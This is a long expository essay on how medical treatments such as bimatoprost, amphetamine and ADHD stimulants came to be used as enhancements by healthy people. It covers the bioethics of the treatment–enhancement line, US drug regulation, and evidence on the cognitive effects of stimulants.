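# How therapies turn into enhancements, and what that predicts for AI-driven cognitive augmentation

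## Treatment, enhancement and the legal line between them

Many drugs, operations and devices that doctors first used to treat illness later attracted healthy people who wanted to look, perform or think better. Medical ethicists call such use enhancement, and they have long disagreed about where treatment ends and enhancement begins. The disagreement matters because regulators, insurers and doctors must decide which uses to approve, pay for or refuse. It now extends to AI assistants, which people use to help them remember, reason and decide. It is unclear whether these tools will follow the course that stimulants or hearing aids took.

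Bimatoprost can be a treatment or an enhancement, depending on who uses it. It is the active ingredient in Lumigan, an eye drop for glaucoma, in which pressure inside the eye can damage the optic nerve. The company Allergan has used it to treat glaucoma since 2001, according to Scientific American's *Latisse*. During late-stage trials of Lumigan, Allergan's researchers noticed that patients' eyelashes were growing, the company's head of research told ABC News in *Lash-Lengthener Latisse Is Glaucoma Drug Lumigan's Second Life* (2008). Allergan then tested the drug for eyelash growth. One volunteer, a 61-year-old woman from St. Louis, had never had glaucoma but thought her lashes were too short. In December 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved bimatoprost for eyelashes under a new name, Latisse. Latisse contains 0.03% bimatoprost, and Allergan also sold glaucoma drops at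 that strength, according to DermNet.

The drug makes eyelashes more prominent, as its buyers want. AbbVie's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2024), the current label, reports a trial in 278 adults. After 16 weeks, 78% of those on the drug had moved up at least one grade on a four-point scale of eyelash prominence, compared with 18% of those who applied the same liquid without the drug. The effect fades when people stop using it. The drug can also darken the iris, probably permanently, and it may make glaucoma drops less effective at lowering eye pressure in people who already use them.

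Treatment, or therapy, is an intervention meant to cure, relieve or prevent a disease or disability. Enhancement is an intervention meant to improve a trait or ability beyond what health requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2026) uses much the same definition and concludes that whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery that strengthens an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races. A rule that placed special controls on "enhancement technologies" would therefore have no definite set of technologies to cover.

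In this literature, "enhancement" conventionally refers only to changes to bodies and brains, not to tools or training, so it excludes software. "Cognitive augmentation" is broader and covers any improvement in how well a person remembers, pays attention, reasons or decides, whether it comes from a drug, a device or a program.

### Three places to draw the line, and a proposal to drop it

People distinguish treatment from enhancement for different purposes. A review by Ana Iltis and co-workers, quoted in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, found that some writers use the distinction to separate permissible interventions from impermissible ones. Others use it to separate what a health professional must provide from what they may provide. It can also define what an insurer should cover. A distinction that works well for insurance may be useless for judging whether an intervention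 is right or wrong.

One way to draw the line is to define treatments as whatever professional standards of care endorse, and enhancements as whatever the medical profession places outside its business. Insurers rely on this definition when they appeal to community standards to separate "medically necessary" from "elective" procedures. But the profession has no agreed philosophy of its limits, and it moves them. Sociologists have written since the 1970s about medicalisation, the process by which a human trait or problem comes to count as a medical condition. For example, people once considered erectile dysfunction an ordinary part of growing old. Medicalisation can do a great deal of good, since people get help they would otherwise have gone without. But if doctors can turn an enhancement into a treatment by adopting it, others, such as a government with a health budget, cannot use doctors'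 customs to decide where to stop.

The normal-function account seeks a firmer basis in biology. It defines health as the ability to do what other people of similar age and sex can do. On this view, proper medicine returns people to that range and to their own earlier place within it, and anything further is enhancement. Enhancement comes in degrees. It may take people to the top of their own potential, past the range they were born to, to the top of the range for the species, or beyond what any human has done. The account is attractive because it gives doctors a single goal against which to measure progress.

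Vaccines are the standard objection. They strengthen the body's resistance before anything has gone wrong, and may raise it above the normal level, yet hardly anyone thinks vaccination lies outside medicine. The account has trouble with disability too. The *Human Enhancement* entry asks whether engineers should design powered wheelchairs to slow down and stop at the distance where a person walking would tire, so as not to "enhance" their users. And if an injury reduced an exceptionally gifted person to average ability, that person would seem to have no claim to treatment. For some of these cases, *Limits to human enhancement* borrows the category "therapeutic enhancements" from Coenen and co-workers, meaning treatments that leave patients performing better than they did before their disease or accident. The category is useful, but using it means accepting that a single intervention can be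 both treatment and enhancement.

Probably the most common answer to the vaccine problem is to define treatment by disease instead of by level of function. On this view, treatment responds to a diagnosable disease or disability, and enhancement works on healthy systems and traits. Vaccines then count as medicine because they guard against disease. Growth hormone is treatment for a child with a diagnosed deficiency and enhancement for a child without one. Doctors and insurers draw the line in much the same way in everyday practice.

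Its weakness is that diagnoses are easy to coin. The FDA approved Latisse, for example, to treat "hypotrichosis of the eyelashes", which the Los Angeles Times' *FDA approves product to plump eyelashes* (2008) explained as "not having enough eyelashes". Allergan expected the product to earn $500 million a year. The FDA's outside advisers had backed it unanimously, "well aware the new indication is not for medical use", according to the Pink Sheet's *Eyelash Growth Drug Gets Panel Nod* (2008). The best evidence for the drug in young people comes from those with no associated medical condition. In a later trial, 19 of 26 adolescents with sparse lashes but no such condition improved on the drug, compared with 1 of 14 without it. The drug showed no clear advantage among children who had been through chemotherapy or who had the hair-loss disease alopecia areata, but those groups had only 16 and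 15 children, so the result does not prove that the drug fails them.

Many traits, such as height and attention, vary continuously, with no natural point at which disease begins. Someone has to choose a diagnostic threshold, below which a person counts as having a condition. Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, accept that medicine must draw such lines to decide who gets medical attention and resources, and add that any line marking where enhancement starts involves a value judgement. Raising the threshold turns enhancement into treatment for everyone between the old and new thresholds, although neither the product nor the people have changed.

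Earp, Sandberg and colleagues (2014), in *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?*, would give up the line between treatment and enhancement. On their welfarist account, an enhancement is any change in a person's biology or psychology that raises the chances of a good life in the circumstances, regardless of whether the person was ill or the intervention is called therapy. Drops that save a glaucoma patient's sight therefore count as an enhancement. Reducing an ability can also count. A soldier might take propranolol to dull memories of combat, and concert performers are well known for taking beta-blockers, the same class of drug, to calm normal nervousness.

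This view has much in its favour. *Well-being and enhancement*, a reassessment of the welfarist account, notes that medicine already covers much that is not healing, including prevention and reproductive technology. It also questions whether classification settles what a health service should offer, since scarce resources or high risks can rule out even care that plainly addresses a disease. But the account is hard to use for tracing or regulating a practice. On the welfarist view, a healthy student who takes a stimulant that does no good has not been enhanced, so nobody can say how common enhancement is without knowing how well the drug works. It is usually easier to find out why people took something than whether it improved their lives. Defining treatment and enhancement by purpose keeps these questions separate, so evidence can be used to judge benefit without changing how a practice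 is classified.

### What the law approves and what it leaves alone

US law defines drugs by their intended use, without separating treatments from enhancements. Under the U.S. Code (2011), a drug is anything intended for use against disease, or anything other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". A product intended to grow eyelashes would therefore be a drug even if nobody had named a condition for it to treat. The definition of a medical device, published on GovInfo, has a matching clause.

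Before selling a new drug, a company must show that it is safe and effective for its intended uses. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, "safe" means that the benefits of a particular use outweigh its risks. A drug found safe for patients with a serious disease has therefore not been shown to be safe for healthy people, who would risk the same side effects without having a disease to treat. Some drugs predate these requirements, since Congress first required proof of safety in 1938 and proof of effectiveness in 1962, according to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress. Each use that meets both requirements appears on the label as an indication.

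The indication limits what the company may sell the drug for, but a licensed physician may prescribe an approved drug for nearly any purpose, because the FDA regulates drugs and their makers while the states regulate clinicians. The exceptions are a small number of drugs to which the FDA has attached special conditions. Prescribing a drug for a purpose or patient group, or at a dose, that is not on the label is called off-label use, and it is legal and common. Bodie cites estimates that 12% to 38% of prescriptions in doctors' offices are off-label. A 2006 study put the figure at 21% and found strong scientific support for only 27% of those off-label prescriptions.

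Much off-label use is ordinary treatment rather than enhancement. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label, and doctors often give children drugs that companies tested only in adults. Enhancement can also be on-label, as with Latisse, which is approved for healthy people. Off-label prescribing figures are therefore a poor measure of how much enhancement takes place.

For the company, the legal line depends on intended use, the purpose for which it offers the product. For devices, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) in the Code of Federal Regulations defines this as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from advertising, spoken statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. When the FDA last revised its rules for drugs and devices, one commenter argued that only promotional claims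 should count. The agency disagreed in the Federal Register (2021), quoting four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had observed in 2000 that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case had left the point open.

Under the device rule, however, a company's product does not acquire a new intended use solely because the company knows that health care providers are using it in an unapproved way. The company can lawfully keep supplying the product as that use grows, provided it does nothing to encourage it. Companies that do encourage unapproved uses risk legal action. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a complaint by the state of Texas that it had promoted the antipsychotic Seroquel for children when the label covered adults.

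Controlled substances are the main exception to the law's disregard for the user's purpose. US law places these drugs in five schedules, which limit their production, prescription and possession, according to whether they have an accepted medical use, their potential for abuse and how likely they are to cause dependence. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *Controlled Substance Schedules* lists amphetamine and methylphenidate (Ritalin) in Schedule II and anabolic steroids, including testosterone, in Schedule III. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription* (1971), a prescription for any controlled drug must have a "legitimate medical purpose" and come from a practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice. The pharmacist shares responsibility, and both are exposed to penalties.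 The legality of a prescription therefore depends on its purpose, but because professional practice determines which purposes are legitimate, the rule has the same weakness as the professional account, which is that more uses count as legitimate as practice widens.

If a healthy person wants a drug that the FDA has approved for a disease, a willing doctor can prescribe it off-label. If the drug is controlled, the prescription needs a medical purpose. A diagnosis will generally supply one, and where the diagnosis rests on a threshold, there may be room to argue about who falls below it. The person may also be able to get pills from a friend, though if the drug is controlled, that is a matter for the police rather than the FDA's drug reviewers. The approval was based on evidence about patients, but it doesn't block any of these routes. The obstacle is a gatekeeper, meaning any person or body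 whose consent the user needs. This is usually the prescriber, but sometimes an insurer or an examination board that can disqualify a candidate.

The same arrangement can limit what is known about the results. Bodie warns that once clinicians have adopted a new use, the manufacturer may see no reason to pay for the trials needed to get it approved, because the product already sells without them. A use can then spread for years without anyone measuring its benefits and harms in the people receiving it.

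### The claim that enhancements arrive as treatments

The *Human Enhancement* entry concludes from these facts that most biomedical tools that could serve as enhancements will first appear as treatments, because a developer can nearly always find some illness that the product helps and use it to justify research, testing and sale. A drug that sharpened thinking in general would probably win approval only for patients with neurological disease, and people whose memories were fading with normal age would then ask for it off-label. On this view, the real difficulty for policy in countries like the United States is controlling access and use after approval, not controlling development.

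Cognitive drugs have fit the pattern so far. Maslen and colleagues found that most substances proposed as cognitive enhancers began as medical treatments, including methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy. One counterexample, also in their entry, is a form of brain stimulation that researchers first tried on healthy people.

One can accept the thesis's historical claim and still doubt its policy conclusion. Bimatoprost did begin as a treatment, but its later use as an enhancement went through the regulator rather than spreading through off-label prescribing. Allergan ran a controlled trial in the people who would use the product, applied for a new indication and got a label with warnings. It expected a large market and had a condition it could name. When a company has no such prospect, or can sell to healthy people without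 seeking approval, the later use is more likely to go unexamined. The order of events is therefore only part of what needs explaining, and the maker's incentives may matter as much.

Seven products or families of products, from amphetamine to brain implants, have a long enough record to test the thesis, provided the comparison uses the same facts for each. The dates of the first medical use and the first use by people without the illness establish whether treatment came first. Who controlled access, and what regulators did and when, show where a government could have intervened and whether it acted before non-medical use spread. Later changes in use also matter, since only some products went back to being mainly medical. The last fact to compare is the evidence of benefit and harm in healthy people, which is often the hardest to establish because the law seldom required anyone to collect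 it.

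## Amphetamine in the United States, 1929 to 1971

Amphetamine is a synthetic stimulant that makes nerve cells in the brain release more dopamine and noradrenaline, which carry signals between cells. People who take it feel more awake and often more cheerful. It also suppresses appetite and raises the pulse and blood pressure. The Romanian chemist Lazăr Edeleanu first made it in 1887, but it had no established medical use until American researchers took it up about 40 years later.

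### From decongestant to antidepressant

A healthy man enjoyed amphetamine's effect on mood before any patient benefited much from the drug. Gordon Alles, a chemist in Los Angeles, wanted to improve on ephedrine, a best-selling medicine for asthma and colds. On June 3, 1929, a doctor injected him with 50 milligrams of amphetamine, according to Distillations' *Fast Times* (2012). His nose cleared within minutes, and he soon noted a "feeling of well being". He thought himself unusually witty at a dinner party that night, then slept badly. A dose by mouth made his first asthma patient euphoric but left her wheezing. An injection a week later relieved her asthma attack but gave her nausea and a headache.

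The first product was nevertheless medical. In the early 1930s the Philadelphia company Smith, Kline & French (SKF) began selling the Benzedrine inhaler for blocked noses, and anyone could buy it at a drugstore without a prescription. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use* (Dodd, Ospina-Pinillos and Markowitz, 2025) reports that each tube held 325 milligrams of amphetamine. That is the amount in about 32 ten-milligram tablets. Some buyers pried the tubes open and swallowed the soaked cotton inside.

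SKF bought the rights to Alles's patented compounds in December 1934 and then looked for an illness that would make them profitable. Amphetamine kept people with narcolepsy awake and seemed to calm the tremors of Parkinson's disease, but both groups were small, so the company decided to sell it for mood. Early in 1937 it wrote to 90,000 doctors that the main use of its new Benzedrine tablets would be "improving mood". Federal law did not yet require SKF to test the drug, but the American Medical Association (AMA) would not let companies advertise in medical journals without evidence of safety and effectiveness. In December 1937 the AMA's drug council accepted the tablets for narcolepsy, Parkinson's disease and mild depression. The main safety study had looked mostly at blood pressure, and nobody had investigated addiction.

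SKF's advertisements described mild depression broadly, with symptoms that included apathy, difficulty concentrating and physical complaints with no apparent physical cause. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen, quoted in Distillations, observes that a third or more of visits to family doctors would fit the description of unexplained physical complaints. Sales of the tablets rose from $95,000 to $175,000 in 1938 and to $300,000 in 1939.

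Healthy students were already using the tablets before the AMA approved them. In 1936 researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the tablets' psychological effects on student volunteers, who noticed that the drug let them stay up and study. By early 1937 *Time* and the *New York Times* were reporting on student misuse. SKF had considered selling the drug as a study aid but never officially did, and it moved quickly to quiet the publicity.

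Also in 1937, the physician Charles Bradley reported on 30 children with behavioural problems at a psychiatric hospital. He had given them Benzedrine for the headaches that followed pneumoencephalography, a painful procedure for X-raying the brain. The drug did not relieve the headaches, but 14 of the children behaved better and did better at school, according to Bradley, their teachers and the children themselves. *The Therapeutic Potential of Amphetamine-like Psychostimulants* reports that the improvement came within a week of treatment. Because all the children were patients, Bradley's report could not show whether the drug would help a healthy child to learn. SKF gave the finding little attention, and it became important only decades later, when doctors began to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

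### Soldiers, dieters and truck drivers

The armed forces were the first organisation to give amphetamine to large numbers of healthy Americans. Days after the United States entered the Second World War, Andrew Ivy, a physiologist at Northwestern University, proposed comparing Benzedrine with other ways of keeping troops awake. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Speedy History of America’s Addiction to Amphetamine*, Benzedrine was habit-forming in his early tests and worked no better than caffeine or methamphetamine, a close chemical relative of amphetamine. Ivy still came to support its use, and by 1942 the military had placed a large order. Medics handed out hundreds of thousands of packets of 5-milligram pills, and by 1943 every American bomber carried some in its emergency kit. In a 1945 survey of fighter pilots who often flew long missions in Europe, about 15% said they used Benzedrine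 frequently.

The military officially issued the pills to fight tiredness, but Rasmussen told Smithsonian magazine that the real reason was their effect on mood, which kept frightened men fighting. Wartime research gives the best early evidence of how the pills affected healthy adults. They kept soldiers awake past the point of exhaustion but had little or no effect on mental ability, and users often overrated their own performance. The British later decided that the lift in morale was not worth the risks.

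Rasmussen estimates that up to 16 million Americans had been exposed to Benzedrine pills by the end of World War II. In 1947, two doctors, Monroe and Drell, reported that some soldiers had come home with an amphetamine habit. Distillations, drawing on Rasmussen's book *On Speed*, puts civilian production at about 750 million pills a year by the end of 1945, enough for a million people to take two a day. Rasmussen's journal article gives a lower figure.

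After the war the typical new user was a woman trying to lose weight, who got the drug from her doctor. SKF hired Ivy to study the drug's toxicity, and he judged it safe for slimming. The company also kept widening its idea of depression. One advertisement for Dexedrine, a stronger form of amphetamine, began "Modern man is a victim of this era" and then listed war, atomic devastation and too much government. Drug companies and doctors eventually claimed more than 30 medical uses for amphetamines, including persistent hiccups. Thousands of walk-in clinics gave dieters brightly coloured mixtures of amphetamine and other drugs after a few minutes' consultation, and the pharmacies that prepared the pills often paid the doctors kickbacks.

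People with no medical reason to take amphetamine, including athletes, students and long-distance truck drivers, used it more and more openly to gain energy or need less sleep. The New Atlantis' *The Downer About Uppers* cites a 1960s survey of one campus in which about a third of students used the drug. Nonmedical users bought it from friends, from pharmacists who ignored the prescription rule, and from dealers at cafés and truck stops.

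### How many people used it

Production figures for the period are rough. *Amphetamine Epidemics*, an encyclopedia entry, gives 3.5 billion tablets for 1958, or about 20 for every US resident, and 10 billion by 1970. Officials in the early 1960s estimated 5 to 8 billion a year, and the FDA claimed at least half reached the illicit market. Rufus King, in *The Drug Hang Up, America's Fifty-Year Folly*, warns that such numbers were easy to inflate, and the FDA was then asking Congress for more power over these drugs.

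The most careful estimates are in Rasmussen's *America's first amphetamine epidemic 1929-1971* (2008). He estimates past rates of drug use from surviving records, a method he calls retrospective epidemiology. He measures medical supply in units of 10 milligrams of pure amphetamine, so that products of different strengths can be added together and compared across decades. He estimates that medical consumption in 1969 was 2.5 billion units, or 12 to 13 for every person in the country. This figure is much lower than the tablet counts, partly because many tablets held less than 10 milligrams and partly because it excludes pills that never reached a patient.

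Production records cannot show how many people took the drug, so estimates of use depend on surveys. One survey from the period, described in UNODC's *The abuse of psychotropic drugs*, covered 7,500 people in New York State. Rasmussen estimates that 3.8 million Americans had used amphetamines non-medically in the year before 1970 ended, and that about 320,000 of them were addicted. The addiction estimate is less reliable because, at that rate, a survey of 7,500 people would include only a dozen or so who were addicted, and some of them would not admit it. Smithsonian magazine gives 3.2 million addicted, ten times Rasmussen's figure, which looks like a misplaced decimal point.

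Medical users of amphetamines outnumbered nonmedical users. *Introduction to On speed* (Rasmussen, 2009) reports that in the late 1960s about one adult in twenty was taking amphetamines on prescription, and at least half as many took them without one.

### Whether doctors were an effective gate

Rasmussen concludes that medical care was the main cause of the epidemic. He blames the drug industry and prescribers, most of whom meant well. In 1970 the head of the federal narcotics bureau reluctantly told Congress that American drug companies had manufactured up to 90% of the amphetamines sold on the street. Illegal laboratories were a minor source.

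A prescription rule limits use only if doctors refuse some patients and people without prescriptions can't get the pills. Neither condition held. Doctors had little reason to refuse amphetamine because they thought it was safe, and complaints such as low spirits or excess weight had no clear diagnostic threshold. Much of what they knew about the drug came from its seller, SKF. The company appears to have ghostwritten articles for doctors from the 1950s, according to a review of *On Speed* in Distillations, and its research contracts let it block inconvenient results. Soma Weiss, a Harvard professor who chaired the AMA's drug council, did not disclose a five-year grant from SKF.

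Once a doctor had prescribed the drug, patients could often get refills without asking again. According to UNODC, Americans filled 58 million new prescriptions and 108 million refills in 1965 for all mood-altering and sedative drugs combined. General practitioners wrote about three-quarters of the prescriptions for such drugs and psychiatrists about one in twenty, so most of the doctors controlling access had no special training in the conditions they were treating.

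Part of the failure lay in the supply chain rather than in prescribing. June's *Protecting Some and Policing Others* (2018) describes a father and son in Houston, the Palmers, who used their licensed wholesale business to order amphetamine legally from manufacturers. The son loaded 50,000 pills into the trunk of his car and sold them at truck stops. No doctor was involved. But the stolen and diverted pills came from an industry whose size depended on prescribing, and Rasmussen argues that widespread prescribing also made warnings hard to believe. It is difficult to persuade people that a drug is dangerous when their doctor gives it to dieters. Better policing of wholesalers would have reduced diversion, but it would still have left millions of medical users, some of whom became dependent on pills they had obtained legally.

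### From prescription rules to production quotas

According to Swann's *Drug Abuse Control Under FDA, 1938-1968*, the FDA first controlled amphetamine in 1938, when it ruled that the drug could not be labeled as safe to use without medical supervision. The tablets then required a prescription, though Dodd and colleagues date this change to 1937. Inhalers were still sold without a prescription. The FDA's authority over pharmacies was uncertain until the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1948. Congress wrote the distinction between prescription and over-the-counter drugs into statute in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951. SKF withdrew its Benzedrine inhaler in 1949, according to Chestnut Health Systems' *Amphetamines The Early Story*, but rival stimulant inhalers remained on sale until the FDA acted against them in 1959.

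Enforcement was energetic but tiny relative to the trade. The FDA taught inspectors to drive trucks so that they could buy pills undercover, and it won 1,300 convictions between 1952 and 1962. But its inspectors could not make arrests or carry guns, and a presidential commission found in 1963 that only 40 of them worked on illegal sales of such drugs. The FDA first charged the Palmers in 1961 but did not get them into jail until 1964.

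The commission's report led to the Drug Abuse Control Amendments of 1965, which required companies to keep records of the drugs they made and sold. Microgram (1970), a federal drug bureau's bulletin, notes that the amendments also limited each prescription to six months and five renewals. A new bureau inside the FDA had armed agents with powers of search and arrest, and it no longer had to prove that a drug had crossed a state line. The bureau took nearly 600 million tablets off the market before President Johnson moved it to the Justice Department in 1968. Distillations nonetheless calls the law virtually unenforceable against overprescribing, because doctors who obliged their patients risked little. They could write another prescription, and companies could still make as much as they could sell.

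The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 did not at first cap amphetamine production, because it put the drug in Schedule III. *Prescription Drug Control Under the Federal Controlled Substances Act* explains that annual limits on manufacture apply only to Schedules I and II. In 1971 the government moved amphetamine to Schedule II, which brought tighter limits on prescribing and a production quota, set each year, on how much companies could make. Earlier rules had relied on thousands of doctors and pharmacists to refuse requests for the drug, or on inspectors to catch those who didn't, but the quota limited total production regardless of what any of them did.

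Effective control came 34 years after the first press reports of non-medical use by students, and 26 years after 1945, when the drug was already in mass production and millions had encountered it in military service. Ignorance explains only part of the delay. In 1938 doctors reported two cases of psychosis in patients taking amphetamine, though they could not tell whether the drug was the cause, and researchers still disputed whether it was addictive until the 1960s. But the government knew by 1963 that its controls were failing.

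Publicity finally led the authorities to act. The journalist Susanna McBee visited a series of diet doctors and got hundreds of pills, often after almost no examination. Her exposé appeared in *LIFE* on January 26, 1968, according to the National Library of Medicine. Smithsonian magazine attributes reform mainly to this article, the deaths of several young white women and a series of congressional hearings. Stories about "speed freaks" in San Francisco had also turned public opinion against a drug that people had previously associated with soldiers and housewives.

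### After the quotas

Legal supply fell sharply. These accounts give no continuous series, but Rasmussen's figures suggest that consumption was still low in 1995. He reports that medical consumption of amphetamine-type stimulants more than quintupled between 1995 and 2005, to 2.6 billion units. Consumption in 1995 must therefore have been below about 520 million units, roughly a fifth of the 1969 level, even with the newer drug Ritalin included. New antidepressants had given doctors an alternative, but they probably do not fully explain the fall. Psychiatrists had turned away from amphetamine well before the controls, and Rasmussen found that total use did not fall at that point.

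Illicit supply also shrank for a time, and methamphetamine was less popular until the late 1980s, according to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*. But criminal groups took over the market that drug companies had supplied, and simpler recipes let amateurs make methamphetamine at home. The Daily Yonder's *Made in the USA* reports that police destroyed more than 10,000 illegal production sites in 2002, nearly 80% of them west of the Mississippi. Rasmussen estimates from treatment admissions that methamphetamine abuse rose about twentyfold between 1983 and 2002. By 2004 some 3 million Americans were using amphetamine-type stimulants non-medically, close to the number in 1970, though the population was about 50% larger.

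The quotas seem to have reduced amphetamine use for more than a decade, but they did not end demand. They also did not keep medical supply low, because the government can raise a quota when doctors prescribe more. By 2005, prescriptions for ADHD had raised medical consumption above its 1969 peak.

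## ADHD drugs as study and work aids

Doctors now prescribe stimulants mainly for ADHD, a condition marked by inattention, restlessness and impulsiveness. Healthy people use the same medicines, chiefly methylphenidate (Ritalin) and mixed amphetamine salts (Adderall), to study and work. Some also take modafinil (Provigil), a newer drug for people who struggle to stay awake. Methylphenidate and amphetamine are Schedule II drugs, so quotas limit their production.

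### How the drugs act

Transporter proteins carry dopamine and noradrenaline back into the nerve cells that released them. Methylphenidate blocks the dopamine transporter and, more weakly, the noradrenaline transporter, so both chemicals act for longer. Amphetamine does much the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil's action is harder to explain. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) reports that it slows the removal of dopamine, affects noradrenaline and changes the levels of two other signalling chemicals, glutamate and GABA. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes its effect on the dopamine transporter as weak and its potential for abuse as lower than that of the other two drugs.

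In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) found little evidence in brain scans that stimulants strengthen attention itself, though many people assume they do. They compared scans of 337 children who had taken a stimulant that morning with scans of more than 5,000 who had not. The groups differed in regions linked to wakefulness and in networks linked to reward, but not in the networks that direct attention. The differences closely resembled those between children who slept longer and those who slept less. Because the children's own doctors had decided who took the drugs, the researchers also scanned five healthy adults for about three hours each, on and off methylphenidate, and saw the same main changes.

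If this account is right, a stimulant makes people more alert and makes a dull task feel more worth doing, but doesn't improve their ability to concentrate. The children's results fit this account. Children with ADHD had better school grades and did better on mental tests if they took a stimulant, and children who slept too little had better grades if they took one. Well-rested children without ADHD did no better on either measure with a stimulant, although they reacted about a tenth of a second faster.

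### How a healthy person becomes a patient

Because attention varies continuously, a diagnosis of ADHD depends on where doctors set the threshold. When Kay and colleagues applied strict criteria, only 20.7% of the children who had taken a stimulant that morning had ADHD, compared with 76.2% under looser criteria. Some children may have missed the strict cut-off because their medicine was working, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

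Adults can use this uncertainty to get a prescription. *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (Greely et al., 2008) describes two kinds of request. Some patients exaggerate or invent symptoms of ADHD. Others admit that they don't meet the criteria but ask for Ritalin for demanding days at work. Since a prescription for a controlled drug needs a medical purpose, patients who admit this give the doctor a weaker basis for prescribing than those who misrepresent their symptoms.

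Healthy users of modafinil can be even harder to distinguish from patients. The FDA has approved the drug for sleepiness caused by narcolepsy, sleep apnoea (interrupted breathing during sleep) and shift-work sleep disorder, which results from working during normal sleeping hours. Greely and colleagues noted that doctors also prescribed it off-label to healthy people who had to stay alert, including physicians on night call. It was rare on the college black market in 2008 because few students had prescriptions to share. Some adults got it from their doctors or bought it online. In the United Kingdom, supplying modafinil without a prescription is illegal but possessing it is legal, according to *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*.

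### The 2008 proposal for responsible use

Greely and colleagues published their article in *Nature* after a seminar at Rockefeller University that the university and the journal funded. They cited a survey in which almost 7% of US university students had used prescription stimulants as study aids, with up to 25% doing so in the past year on some campuses. They expected the practice to grow, and their central proposal was to presume that mentally competent adults should be free to use drugs for cognitive enhancement.

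The article compared enhancement drugs with familiar ways of improving the mind. Reading, exercise and sleep also change the brain, so a drug's effect on the brain cannot by itself justify a ban. Greely and colleagues used similar comparisons to answer three common objections. The first was that enhancement is cheating. They replied that doping in sport is cheating because the rules forbid it, and that an examination board would have to write such a rule and explain why it still allowed private tutors and coffee. The second was that enhancement is unnatural, which is also true of clothes and medical care. On the third, drug abuse, they noted that the law already treats caffeine differently from heroin because of the harm each might do, so an enhancer should not be rejected merely because it is a drug.

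Greely and colleagues took three other concerns more seriously: the drugs' safety in healthy people, coercion, and fairness. People might feel forced to take a drug to keep up with classmates or coworkers. American soldiers can already be legally ordered to take medication for the sake of performance. In an exam that only a fixed share of candidates can pass, a stimulant gives a positional advantage, meaning a benefit that comes from being ahead of others and shrinks when everyone has it. To address this, they suggested that schools could offer enhancers free to every candidate. They also thought a drug that improved lasting learning would be easier to defend than one that only raised marks on the day.

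Their policy combined research on healthy users, guidelines from professional bodies, public education and limited changes to the law. The law would stop treating people who used safe enhancers as felons. It would also let companies market the drugs to healthy adults if they first supplied evidence of safety and effectiveness, much as Allergan did for Latisse.

Critics thought the proposal was premature. The neurologist Anjan Chatterjee argued in 2009, according to *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, that researchers needed to know far more about benefits and risks before healthy people used such drugs. Maslen and colleagues noted in 2014 that there were still no long-term studies of methylphenidate or modafinil as enhancers. Shanks (2008), in *Nature Makes News*, mocked the article for urging society to accept enhancement while admitting it was too early to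 know whether "these new drugs" were safe and effective. The quotation is slightly unfair, since Greely and colleagues wrote those words about experimental memory drugs, not Ritalin. But the order of their proposal is open to question, because they asked for a presumption of access at the same time as the research that might justify it.

The article gave less space to a moral objection from Leon Kass, who sees an important difference between improving oneself by effort and doing so by biotechnology. Greely and colleagues wrote that others had "persuasively rejected" such arguments, citing as their example a book by John Harris, one of their co-authors. According to the article's official record, two authors disclosed that they consulted for pharmaceutical companies. *Smart Drugs “As Common As Coffee”* describes research that criticized newspapers for exaggerating how many people used these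 drugs, which risked encouraging others to try them.

Much of the disagreement depends on how well the drugs work. Greely and colleagues accepted that how much risk a person may reasonably take depends on the likely benefit. If healthy adults get almost no benefit, even a small risk weakens the case for access.

### What the drugs do for healthy people

Roberts and colleagues combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of single doses in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between drug and placebo scores divided by the normal spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Methylphenidate had an overall effect of 0.21 and modafinil 0.12, while dextroamphetamine (Dexedrine) had no detectable effect. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 would move an average person from the 50th percentile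 to about the 58th.

Methylphenidate had a larger effect on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) than on inhibitory control (0.27), the ability to hold back an automatic response. Modafinil helped people update what they were holding in memory (0.28). These figures may not be exact, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked the necessary data. They also summarise a 2015 analysis by Ilieva and co-workers that pooled methylphenidate with amphetamine. It found a similar effect on memory after a delay (0.45), but none on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

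Tests of Adderall itself have been less encouraging. *Enhancement stimulants* tested it on healthy volunteers in a placebo-controlled study and found no effect on any of numerous measures of memory, creativity and other abilities. The study was large enough to detect medium effects but could have missed small ones. *Pharmacological Human Enhancement* cites a 2017 survey of 898 undergraduates without ADHD in which users of cognitive enhancers gained no advantage in grades over non-users. The survey can't rule out a benefit, since struggling students may be more likely to take the drugs.

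Most laboratory tests are much simpler than the work people take stimulants for, so Bowman and colleagues used the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle in computer science. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had to choose the most valuable set that stayed within a weight limit. Picking the items with the highest value per unit of weight solves only the easiest versions. Twelve items can be combined in 4,096 ways, so people need a systematic method. Planning a delivery route is hard in the same way.

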